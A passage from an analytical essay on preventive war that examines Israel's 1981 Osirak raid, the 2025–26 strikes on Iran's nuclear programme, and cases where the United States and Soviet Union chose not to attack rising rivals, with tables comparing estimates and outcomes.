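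### What the Osirak reactor could have produced

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor near Baghdad, which the French called Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different model that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France did not supply it, according to the political scientist Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

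By the autumn of 1980, Israeli ministers were discussing an attack on Iraq's nuclear reactor. Time's *Attack* attributes these discussions partly to an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year. The ministers disagreed about whether to strike, but on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, which had not yet started running. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

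Iraq could have made plutonium by placing natural uranium in or around the reactor's core. The table combines figures that Reiter collected with those in a CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The last column assumes that a bomb needs 5 kg, which is enough only for a very advanced design.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, with uranium in the core's empty positions | 1 kg | 5 years |
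| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| CIA, with uranium packed around the core | Up to 10 kg | 6 months |

Israel's figure was high but physically possible, but all these figures depend on nobody noticing what Iraq was doing. Reiter reports that Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make one bomb. French technicians worked at the site every day, and international inspectors would have visited up to twice a month. The work would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France supplied the fuel. The CIA analysts strongly believed that packing uranium around the core would be very hard to hide.

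Sceptics of inspection had some evidence too. Iraq kept inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid on the site, and it had promised to admit French technicians only until 1989. But even if Iraq had waited for the technicians to leave, or expelled them, it would still have needed fuel from France. The reactor could have helped Iraq towards a bomb over many years, but a bomb within a year was very unlikely.

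### What Iraq did after the raid

Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb before Israel's 1981 strike. In a private meeting in March 1979, he told senior officials that Iraq would seek one from its "Soviet friends". He said it would deter Israel from using its own nuclear weapons while Iraq fought a long war of attrition to win back Arab land, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011).

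Saddam had done much less to get a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Fields quotes her article, which describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter cites a claim that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. That claim comes from the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people familiar with the programme accused of lying or exaggerating.

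In September 1981 Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that the Osirak reactor was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere on enriching uranium.

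Reiter writes that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the 1981 raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures come from Hamza and Jafar, which is a reason for caution. They also don't show how much of the growth came soon after the raid rather than late in the decade.

Iraq hid the new programme well. In 1983 CIA analysts still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". State Department analysts had been more accurate in August 1981. According to The Independent (2021), they wrote that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a bomb.

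The extra money bought little at first. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. The programme progressed only after Saddam's son-in-law took over and began buying equipment abroad. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

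### Whether the raid bought decisive time

Many people credit the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera* takes this view, as did the Israeli specialists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* in 1990. Former President Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing".

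Reiter thinks the best version of the argument is Jeremy Tamsett's, from 2004. Tamsett argued that Israel forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a route Iraq could not master in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. The CIA analysts wrote that the raid had ended Iraq's short-term options until it rebuilt the reactor. They also thought Saddam's public call after the raid for Arab nuclear weapons had made his Western suppliers more wary.

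Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, two and a half times the highest figure in the table. He adds that France would have cut off the fuel, and that Iraq was still able to buy centrifuge technology from West Germany. Iraq also had not finished designing a bomb by 1991, and it would have needed a design whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium.

Assessments of the 1981 raid differ mainly over what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If he would have started a serious programme within a few years anyway, the raid removed a possible source of plutonium with few drawbacks, but if he would have let the work drift, the raid helped create the danger it was meant to prevent. The Iraqi sources show that the work was drifting in 1981, but Saddam's remarks of 1979 make it uncertain that this would have lasted.

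Any delay the raid caused was decisive only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, after which inspectors dismantled the programme. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Saddam would otherwise most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s. Israel's leaders could not have counted on that invasion in 1981.

The raid also left Iraq with about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium that France had delivered as reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to turn this fuel into a bomb, but ran out of time.

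### When a delay is worth having

A strike can delay a nuclear programme but also make the rival more determined to finish it. Suppose a state needs one year to build a bomb, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it will decide to start now and a 70 per cent chance that it never will. Over the next ten years, its enemy would face a bomb for an average of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 years.

| Time needed to build a bomb | Expected years facing a bomb if the chance stays at 30% | If the chance rises to 50% | Chance at which the strike gains nothing |
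|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (no strike) | 2.7 | – | – |
| 3 years (after a strike) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 39% |
| 6 years (after a strike) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 68% |

A strike that adds five years to the time a rival needs to build a bomb is useful even if it makes the rival much more determined, but one that adds two years does harm if it raises the chance that the rival tries to build one from 30 to 50 per cent. The example leaves out the harm and expense of the strike itself and the possibility of repeating it. A rival that expects to be bombed again might also give up, which would lower the chance.

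### What Iran had in June 2025

Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been. Just before the attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers had limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and the agency calculated that the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

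Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent. Enrichment removes unwanted atoms, and natural uranium has about 140 of them for every atom of uranium-235, the useful kind. At 60 per cent, fewer than one remains for each atom of uranium-235.

The agency's figures were reliable because its inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* in The Business Times. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to sources cited in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

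American and Israeli officials disagreed much more about Iran's intentions. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The IAEA also says that Iran ended its organised programme in 2003, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*.

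Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, that Iran had recently taken new steps to turn its uranium into weapons. He said it could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months. Israel has published too little of its evidence for outsiders to judge whether those steps amounted to a decision to build one.

President Donald Trump said that month that Gabbard was wrong. She then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. This estimate of Iran's capability was compatible with her March testimony that Iran had not decided to produce one, though many people took it as a reversal.

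### Rival estimates of the damage

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran reported 1,060 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed 33 people in Israel. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but official estimates of the damage varied widely.

| Who made the estimate | When it became public | Effect on the programme |
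|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | June 2025 | Delayed by a few months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Set back by many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Severely damaged, but able to resume some enrichment within months |
| US Defense Department | July 2025 | Set back by about two years |
| US intelligence agencies, according to Reuters | May 2026 | Nine months to a year from a bomb, up from three to six months |

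Some of these estimates may be compatible because they measure different things. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, and replacing them could take years. But Iran might need much less time to make a single bomb if it still has its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and can set up a few centrifuges.

The Reuters figures imply that the strikes delayed a first bomb by about six months. In the ten-year example, a rise in the chance of a decision from 30 to 32 per cent would cancel out that delay. This comparison understates what the strikes achieved, because destroying the plants also limits how many bombs Iran could make after the first.

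### Fighting and inspections up to November 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. According to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, the text of which was published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran's president signed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency. The report also records that Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo in September but declared that agreement void on 20 November.

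Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. American forces aimed mainly at Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, and Israel also hit several nuclear sites. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April.

In early May, Reuters' sources said that after two months of war, the American estimate was still that Iran was nine months to a year from acquiring a nuclear weapon. Some analysts thought the estimate hadn't changed because few nuclear targets remained that aircraft could easily destroy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Iran was less likely to rush for a bomb now that it had lost much of its air defence. American officials were also discussing ground raids to seize Iran's uranium, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

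The truce did not hold. Iran and the United States agreed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American forces were striking Iran again by 22 July. It added that intelligence analysts doubted the strikes would soften Iran's negotiating position. In early September, Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported new American assessments that Iran was determined to continue the war.

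Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September 2026 but could not enter the other sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its reporting obligations. The agency's November report gave no location or condition for the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or for another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

It also raised concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is. Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex where Iran stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*).

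The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The inspectors' inability to verify this is not evidence that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons programme.

Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. On 13 November Rubio said there was no further need for military action, because economic pressure was hurting Iran so much. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reported three days later that the secretary of Iran's security council had refused to send any enriched uranium abroad. Iran says it needs the material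 for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

### Which of the five questions have answers for Iran

Iran was getting closer to being able to build a bomb before June 2025, so in that sense at least, power was shifting. It had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent only in 2021, and inspectors measured the stock as it grew. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, the supposed nuclear programme did not exist.

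The evidence only partly shows whether the shift went as far and as fast as leaders believed. The amount of uranium Iran had is well established up to June 2025, but the American and Israeli governments disagreed about whether Iran was working on the other parts of a bomb. Nobody outside Iran can say how far the country has got since then.

The United States helped to cause the shift. Fields notes that, according to the IAEA, Iran was complying with the 2015 agreement when Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent. But Iran had built enrichment plants in secret long before the agreement, and some of the limits would have expired by 2031, so it might have built up a large stock of enriched uranium later even if the United States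 had stayed in.

If the American estimate is right, force had not stopped the shift by May 2026, and the war had already done serious harm. Iran had severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. By late August the war was also draining American military stocks, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). The strikes achieved more than the estimate suggests if the missing uranium is buried where Iran can't recover it, but they may have achieved less if Iran has moved it to a secret site.

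It is still unknown whether Iran would have built a bomb and used it to threaten its neighbours. It may be refusing to admit inspectors because it is building one in secret, because it fears another attack, or because it wants something to bargain with. The strikes on its leaders make older estimates of Iran's intentions less useful, since different people may now be making the decision. Historians learned what Saddam had said in private in 1979 only after American forces captured his government's records in 2003, and no comparable Iranian records are available.

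## States that saw a window and did not fight

When a state sees a rival's rise coming and waits, historians can later compare what its officials feared with what the rival did with its new strength. An attack to stop the rise makes that comparison impossible. American officials discussed attacking first while the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons after 1945, and again before China's first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States waited both times. Soviet officials discussed attacking China first in 1969, when it had a few nuclear weapons and was building more, and the Soviet Union also waited.

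### The end of the American nuclear monopoly

American leaders knew from 1945 that their monopoly on atomic bombs would not last long. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union carried one out the next month. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) lists this test and Mao Zedong's victory in China among the shocks that led to NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of planning, led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950.

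NSC-68 gave 1954 as the year of greatest danger. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of that year, enough to land 100 on American targets and so perhaps to make a surprise attack tempting. The table compares its forecasts with later estimates by the nuclear researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen and with official American figures. The forecasts are for mid-year and the other numbers are for year-end.

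| Year | Soviet bombs forecast in NSC-68 | Soviet bombs, later estimate | American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 | 299 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 841 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 | 1,703 |

The forecast of how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would have was good, if a little high, but the forecast of its ability to deliver them was worse. NSC-68 stated in 1950 that the Soviet Union had more than enough bombers for this. However, the main Soviet bomber could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight, and bombers with a longer range did not enter service until the mid-1950s.

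The American arsenal grew much faster, partly because of the alarm. NSC-68 was still awaiting approval when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The war ended the argument over money, and American military spending rose from 13.1 billion dollars in 1950 to 46.6 billion in 1954. The United States therefore kept a huge lead in bombs, but a few years later than NSC-68 predicted, it lost the ability to fight the Soviet Union without risking its own cities.

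### How close Americans came to preventive war

Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that many officials, officers and scientists took preventive war seriously between 1945 and 1954. The idea was especially common in the air force, but the historian Gentile notes that it clashed with a strong American reluctance to attack first. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested publicly that Americans might have to become "aggressors for peace". A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The White House disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

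Trachtenberg also found that the changing balance affected how much risk American leaders would take. In the winter of 1950–51 they avoided widening the Korean War, partly because they thought the United States was not yet ready for a general war. By 1953 the buildup was well advanced, and they were much more willing to threaten escalation. Van Evera found the same growing boldness in his American case.

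In 1950, before he became president, Dwight Eisenhower said that "there is no such thing as a preventive war", because nobody had explained to him how war prevents war, according to johnw's newsletter *Project Solarium III*. As president, in the summer of 1953, he asked three teams to argue for rival strategies. The most aggressive team wanted to break up the Soviet bloc and warned that time was working against the United States, according to the summaries in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*.

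On 8 September 1953, weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, Eisenhower wrote in a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the United States might have to stay ready indefinitely to retaliate instantly against a Soviet attack. He asked whether, if the expense threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, its duty to future generations would require it to start a war at the best moment it could choose. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy* includes the memorandum among its documents on that year's strategy review.

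Eisenhower considered what would follow if the United States could not afford deterrence, but decided that it could. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to bring on a war deliberately before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this would violate American principles. By the end of the year official policy had ruled out preventive war. The State Department's later *Draft Paper* would consider "preventive war" only if a Soviet attack was imminent, which is really preemption.

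Moral objections mattered, but so did doubts that the United States could win without unacceptable losses. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could have overrun western Europe, so America's allies would have suffered much of the harm. NSC-68 made a similar argument against attacking. Eisenhower also worried about what would follow a victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what the civilised world would do with a ruined and starving area stretching from Germany to the Pacific.

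These doubts help explain why the United States, with 299 atomic bombs, did not attack the Soviet Union, which had five. The American lead in bombs was much larger than the advantage it gave in a war for Europe, so American planners put their chance of winning lower than the bomb counts alone would suggest.

### What the Soviet Union did with its bomb

The Soviet Union did not attack the United States or western Europe in 1954 or later. Soviet and East European war plans that have become public since 1989 mostly begin with a Western attack, though planners may have written them that way for political reasons.

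The bomb probably made Soviet leaders bolder. A Soviet summary of Joseph Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in the spring of 1950 lists the new Soviet bomb among the reasons the United States might stay out of a war in Korea. The Communist victory in China and signs of American indifference to Korea mattered too. From 1958 to 1961 Nikita Khrushchev used the threat of nuclear war to try to push Western troops out of Berlin, and in 1962 he put missiles in Cuba. It was reasonable to fear that a stronger Soviet Union would apply more pressure, but fears that it would win large concessions, or attack once it had enough bombs, turned out to be wrong.

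### Why the United States let China test a bomb

Mao ordered work on a nuclear bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. American analysts expected a first test in 1963 or 1964, although air force intelligence thought it might come as early as 1961. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes a 1960 intelligence estimate warning that Chinese leaders' arrogance and revolutionary fervour might lead them to misjudge risks, and that a bomb would make such misjudgements more dangerous.

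One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified papers to describe what he and his successor feared. Some officials expected a test to impress Asian governments so much that they would move closer to China and away from the United States. Others expected more countries to seek nuclear weapons. A Pentagon report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* warned that within "a few short years" China would be able to destroy much of the United States, and that any serious conflict might then kill 100 million people.

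Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. In June 1963, participants in a White House meeting on a nuclear test ban mentioned an "accidental drop" on them, according to a diary quoted in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). U.S. officials also talked with Taiwan's government about a commando raid.

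Kennedy most wanted Soviet help, because China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled. But Khrushchev showed no interest, and the Soviet ambassador was more worried about American plans to share nuclear weapons with West Germany. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs studied options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, and admitted that none was sure to make China accept a test ban.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best argument against attacking. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963 described the bomb's military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. In later papers, reproduced in Burr and Richelson's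 *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), Johnson wrote that a strike might miss some plants, that China could rebuild, and that the political damage would be severe and lasting. He conceded that a successful strike would reduce India's reasons for seeking a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike on China's nuclear program. But on 15 September 1964, seven weeks before an election, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They were still willing to act with the Soviet Union, which again declined.

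China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. In 1962 the CIA did not know that a large plant at Lanzhou was for enriching uranium, and a July 1963 report still misjudged the plant's progress. American aircraft had photographed the site, so a raid might have included it, but planners were choosing targets without knowing how China was making its bomb.

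The forecast that China would become a nuclear power was right, and its timing was good. Most of the expected consequences did not follow. Asian governments did not rush to China's side, and on the day of its first test in 1964 China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its first missile able to reach most of the United States entered service only in 1981. By then American presidents had spent a decade courting China as a partner against the Soviet Union, a shift nobody could have counted on at the time of the test. The fear of proliferation came closest to being right, since India began preparing for a nuclear explosion soon after the Chinese test and carried one out in 1974.

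### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River on 2 March 1969, killing about thirty Soviet soldiers. Most historians think Mao wanted to deter further Soviet pressure on the border and to rally support at home, although attacking a superpower less than five years after China's first nuclear test looks like the recklessness that American analysts had predicted. Mao's small nuclear arsenal gave him little protection.

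The Soviet Union sent reinforcements and destroyed a Chinese unit in Central Asia that August. Days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if Soviet forces destroyed China's nuclear plants. In September Victor Louis, a journalist with links to the Soviet secret police, wrote in a London newspaper that such a strike was possible.

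It is uncertain how seriously the Soviet leaders considered attacking China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, while other officers warned that a smaller strike would bring on a long war with a country of 800 million people. Shevchenko was not in the leadership and wrote years afterwards. Soviet hints to foreigners about an attack may have been meant to frighten China into negotiating, as Michael Gerson argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010).

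Whether or not the hints were a bluff, they got China to negotiate. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October, while Chinese leaders were leaving the capital because they feared an attack. The talks gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait. China also had about fifty nuclear weapons by later estimates, and Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying them all before one reached a city in the Soviet Far East. The United States discouraged an attack too. President Richard Nixon told his advisers in August that a Chinese defeat would not serve American interests, and an American official said publicly in September that his government would be deeply concerned by a wider war.

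China went on to build missiles that could reach Moscow but never used them to take Soviet territory. The Soviet Union still spent heavily because it feared China, keeping more than forty divisions near the border by the mid-1970s. The two governments restored normal relations in 1989 and then settled the border by treaty.

### Whether democracy explains the restraint

Two of these three decisions were American, which fits Schweller's 1992 claim that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rival of comparable power. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* argues that declining democracies have instead come to terms with the rival, found allies or built up their strength. The claim does not cover attacks on weak countries, which voters may tolerate because they expect them to be quick.

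The invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the strikes on Iran therefore don't refute Schweller's claim, but Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is stronger evidence against it. Egypt had a much larger population and was acquiring more modern weapons. Schweller's defenders can reply that Israel still had the better army and had Britain and France on its side. Levy considers the claim too strong, but thinks it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states.

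One reason he gives is that an elected leader who starts a preventive war suffers the political damage at once, while the harm from waiting can fall on a successor. Lyndon Johnson's caution before the 1964 election fits this well. But research on risk suggests that people gamble more readily when they expect a loss, so decline may make politicians somewhat less cautious than usual.

Undemocratic states also held back, as the Soviet Union did in 1969 and Germany did in 1905. Schweller himself notes that authoritarian France stayed out in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria. Democracy may have made American restraint more likely, but the United States would probably have held back anyway because of the expected damage, its allies' worries and doubt that a strike would work.

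### What the peace can and cannot prove

Leaders who waited usually doubted that war was inevitable. In the Iraq example, a danger five times as harmful as a war justified attacking only if it was more than 20 per cent likely. That assumes the attack ends the danger for good. If attacking would only halve the likelihood, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Moltke had treated war as certain, but Eisenhower, who saw the same kind of trend, waited because he thought war could be avoided and victory would solve little.

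The superpowers stayed at peace from 1954 to 1989, but that does not prove he was right about the odds. The next table shows how likely those 35 years of peace would have been at different yearly risks of war.

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 35 years of peace | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 30% |
| 2% | 49% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% | 83% |

If the risk of war was 2 per cent a year, the chance of lasting peace was about even, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the world was fairly safe or dangerous but lucky. At 1 per cent a year, the total chance of war was 30 per cent. By the illustrative figures, that would have justified a preventive war that ended the danger permanently, but not one that only halved it. Luck may have helped keep the peace during the Cuban missile crisis. By one officer's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American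 ships prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo before his colleagues calmed him.

Deterrence also complicates the inference. The Soviet Union may have stayed out of western Europe because it never wanted a war there, or because the American buildup after 1950 made one too dangerous. If the buildup deterred it, NSC-68 was right about the threat, and rearming was a less destructive response than fighting.

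The cases show that officials can correctly forecast the loss of an advantage and still be wrong about what will follow. The Americans expected Soviet and Chinese bombs, and both arrived roughly on the scale or at the time predicted. The worst consequences they feared from those bombs did not follow, for whatever reasons. An accurate forecast of a rival's weapons therefore justifies only part of an attacker's fear.

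A state can also underestimate its decline and choose not to fight. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a German border region where the peace treaty banned them, and Britain and France did not fight although they were still stronger. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that British and French leaders feared that even a successful war would divide their publics and leave an unstable peace. Levy's research with Norrin Ripsman suggests that British leaders also expected German superiority to be temporary, because Britain was rearming. British aircraft production did overtake Germany's in 1940, but France surrendered that June.

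## What the cases show together

The table lists answers to the five questions for nine attacks, then for four cases in which a state saw a window and waited. An asterisk marks an answer on which historians or analysts disagree.

| Case | Was power shifting? | As far and fast as believed? | Would the rival have exploited it? | Had the state caused it? | Could force stop it at an acceptable cost? |
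|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan against Russia, 1904 | Yes | Nearly | Probably, in Korea | Partly | Yes, with luck |
| Germany against Russia, 1914 | Yes* | To 1917 yes, later no* | By pressure in the Balkans* | Partly | No |
| Germany against Britain and France, 1939–40 | Yes | Yes | No | Largely | No |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941 | Yes | The Soviet army was already stronger than believed | Not in 1941, later unclear* | Partly | No |
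| Japan against the United States, 1941 | Yes | Yes | By pressure over China, probably not by attack* | Oil yes, warships mostly no | No |
| Israel against Egypt, 1956 | Yes, though French arms offset much of it | No, slower | Possibly, after some years* | Partly* | Briefly* |
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | Slowly | No, slower | Possibly | Partly* | For a time* |
| United States against Iraq, 2003 | No | No | Unknown | No shift to cause | No programme to stop |
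| Israel and the United States against Iran, since 2025 | Yes | Uranium yes, weapons work unknown* | Unknown | Partly | Not by May 2026* |
| Britain and France waited, 1936 | Yes | Britain thought it temporary | Yes | Hardly | Untested |
| United States waited, 1945–54 | Yes | Soviet bombs nearly, bombers no | By pressure, not attack | Hardly | Untested |
| United States waited, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | Untested |
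| Soviet Union waited, 1969 | Yes | Soviet forecast unclear | No | Partly, by earlier technical aid | Untested |

### Where leaders went wrong

Leaders were rarely wrong that power was shifting. Iraq in 2003 is the only case with no shift, and among the rest, scholars dispute the shift only in the case of Germany in 1914.

Leaders were more often wrong about how fast their position would worsen. Israel expected both Egypt in 1956 and Iraq in 1981 to become dangerous sooner than was likely. American officials in 1950 believed the Soviet Union had a bomber force that it would not have for several more years. The best forecasts, by Japan in 1904 and 1941 and by Germany in 1939, rested mainly on ships, railways and factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide. The worst concerned secret programmes, or how quickly soldiers would master new weapons. American estimates of the Soviet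 and Chinese bombs were fairly good, though, despite the secrecy. Some leaders were instead too optimistic. Germany badly underestimated the army it attacked in 1941, and British leaders in 1936 expected German superiority to pass.

Attackers usually assumed that a rival would turn on them once it grew stronger. Japan was probably right about this in 1904, at least over Korea. But the rival most certain to exploit its rise was Germany in 1936, when Britain and France chose not to fight. Most of the other rivals were more likely to demand concessions than to attack.

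The leaders' most common visible mistake was misjudging the results of war. Of the nine attacks, only Japan's in 1904 clearly brought the attacker more gains than losses, and five clearly did not. Leaders may have misjudged their rivals' intentions just as often, but those mistakes are harder to detect, because historians can see how a war ended much more easily than they can see what a rival would have done in peace.

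Every state that attacked in response to a real shift had helped cause that shift. But the attacker's own policy was the main cause only for Germany in 1939 and for Japan's loss of oil in 1941.

### How often decline leads to war

These thirteen cases can't show how often decline leads to war, since each was included only because someone saw a window. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) instead selects cases by decline. It identifies eighteen since 1870 in which a great power fell in the world ranking of economic output and did not regain its place for at least five years.

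*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the two scholars' Belfer Center summary of their findings, reports that war broke out near the change of rank in one to four of the eighteen cases. In eleven to fifteen cases the state retrenched, meaning it cut its military spending, shed commitments or relied more on allies. Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute.

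The states that declined fastest retrenched most, although the theory of preventive war implies that a fast decline should make fighting now more attractive. States in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, compared with 1.75 for great powers in general.

Whether retrenchment restored these states' power is less certain. Six of the fifteen that retrenched regained their former rank, and none of the three that did not retrench did. But even if each of those three had the same 40 per cent chance of recovering as the states that retrenched, all three would have failed about one time in five.

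A ranking by output measures actual decline, whether or not leaders noticed it. In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of the pair's later book, Zelikow (2019) objects that people act on what they believe about decline. The ranking misses Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. It also shows no American decline, although American officials debated preventive war between 1949 and 1954. He would have preferred a list of the occasions when a great power seriously debated its decline. He expects that list would be much longer and would still show many states retrenching successfully.

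Zelikow also draws attention to how a state's successful recovery affects its neighbours. Russia responded sensibly to its defeat by Japan by retrenching, but its recovery alarmed Germany before 1914 and opened a window of vulnerability for Germany.

Walker (2008), in *Strategies of prevention*, studied both the trend in relative power and leaders' perceptions of it, but only for Britain, Russia and the United States. He used an index of national capabilities to find when each country had been declining relative to particular rivals since 1816, then traced how its leaders responded. They mostly preferred measures short of force, such as Britain's alliance with a rising Japan.

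### Whether a shift in power predicts an attack

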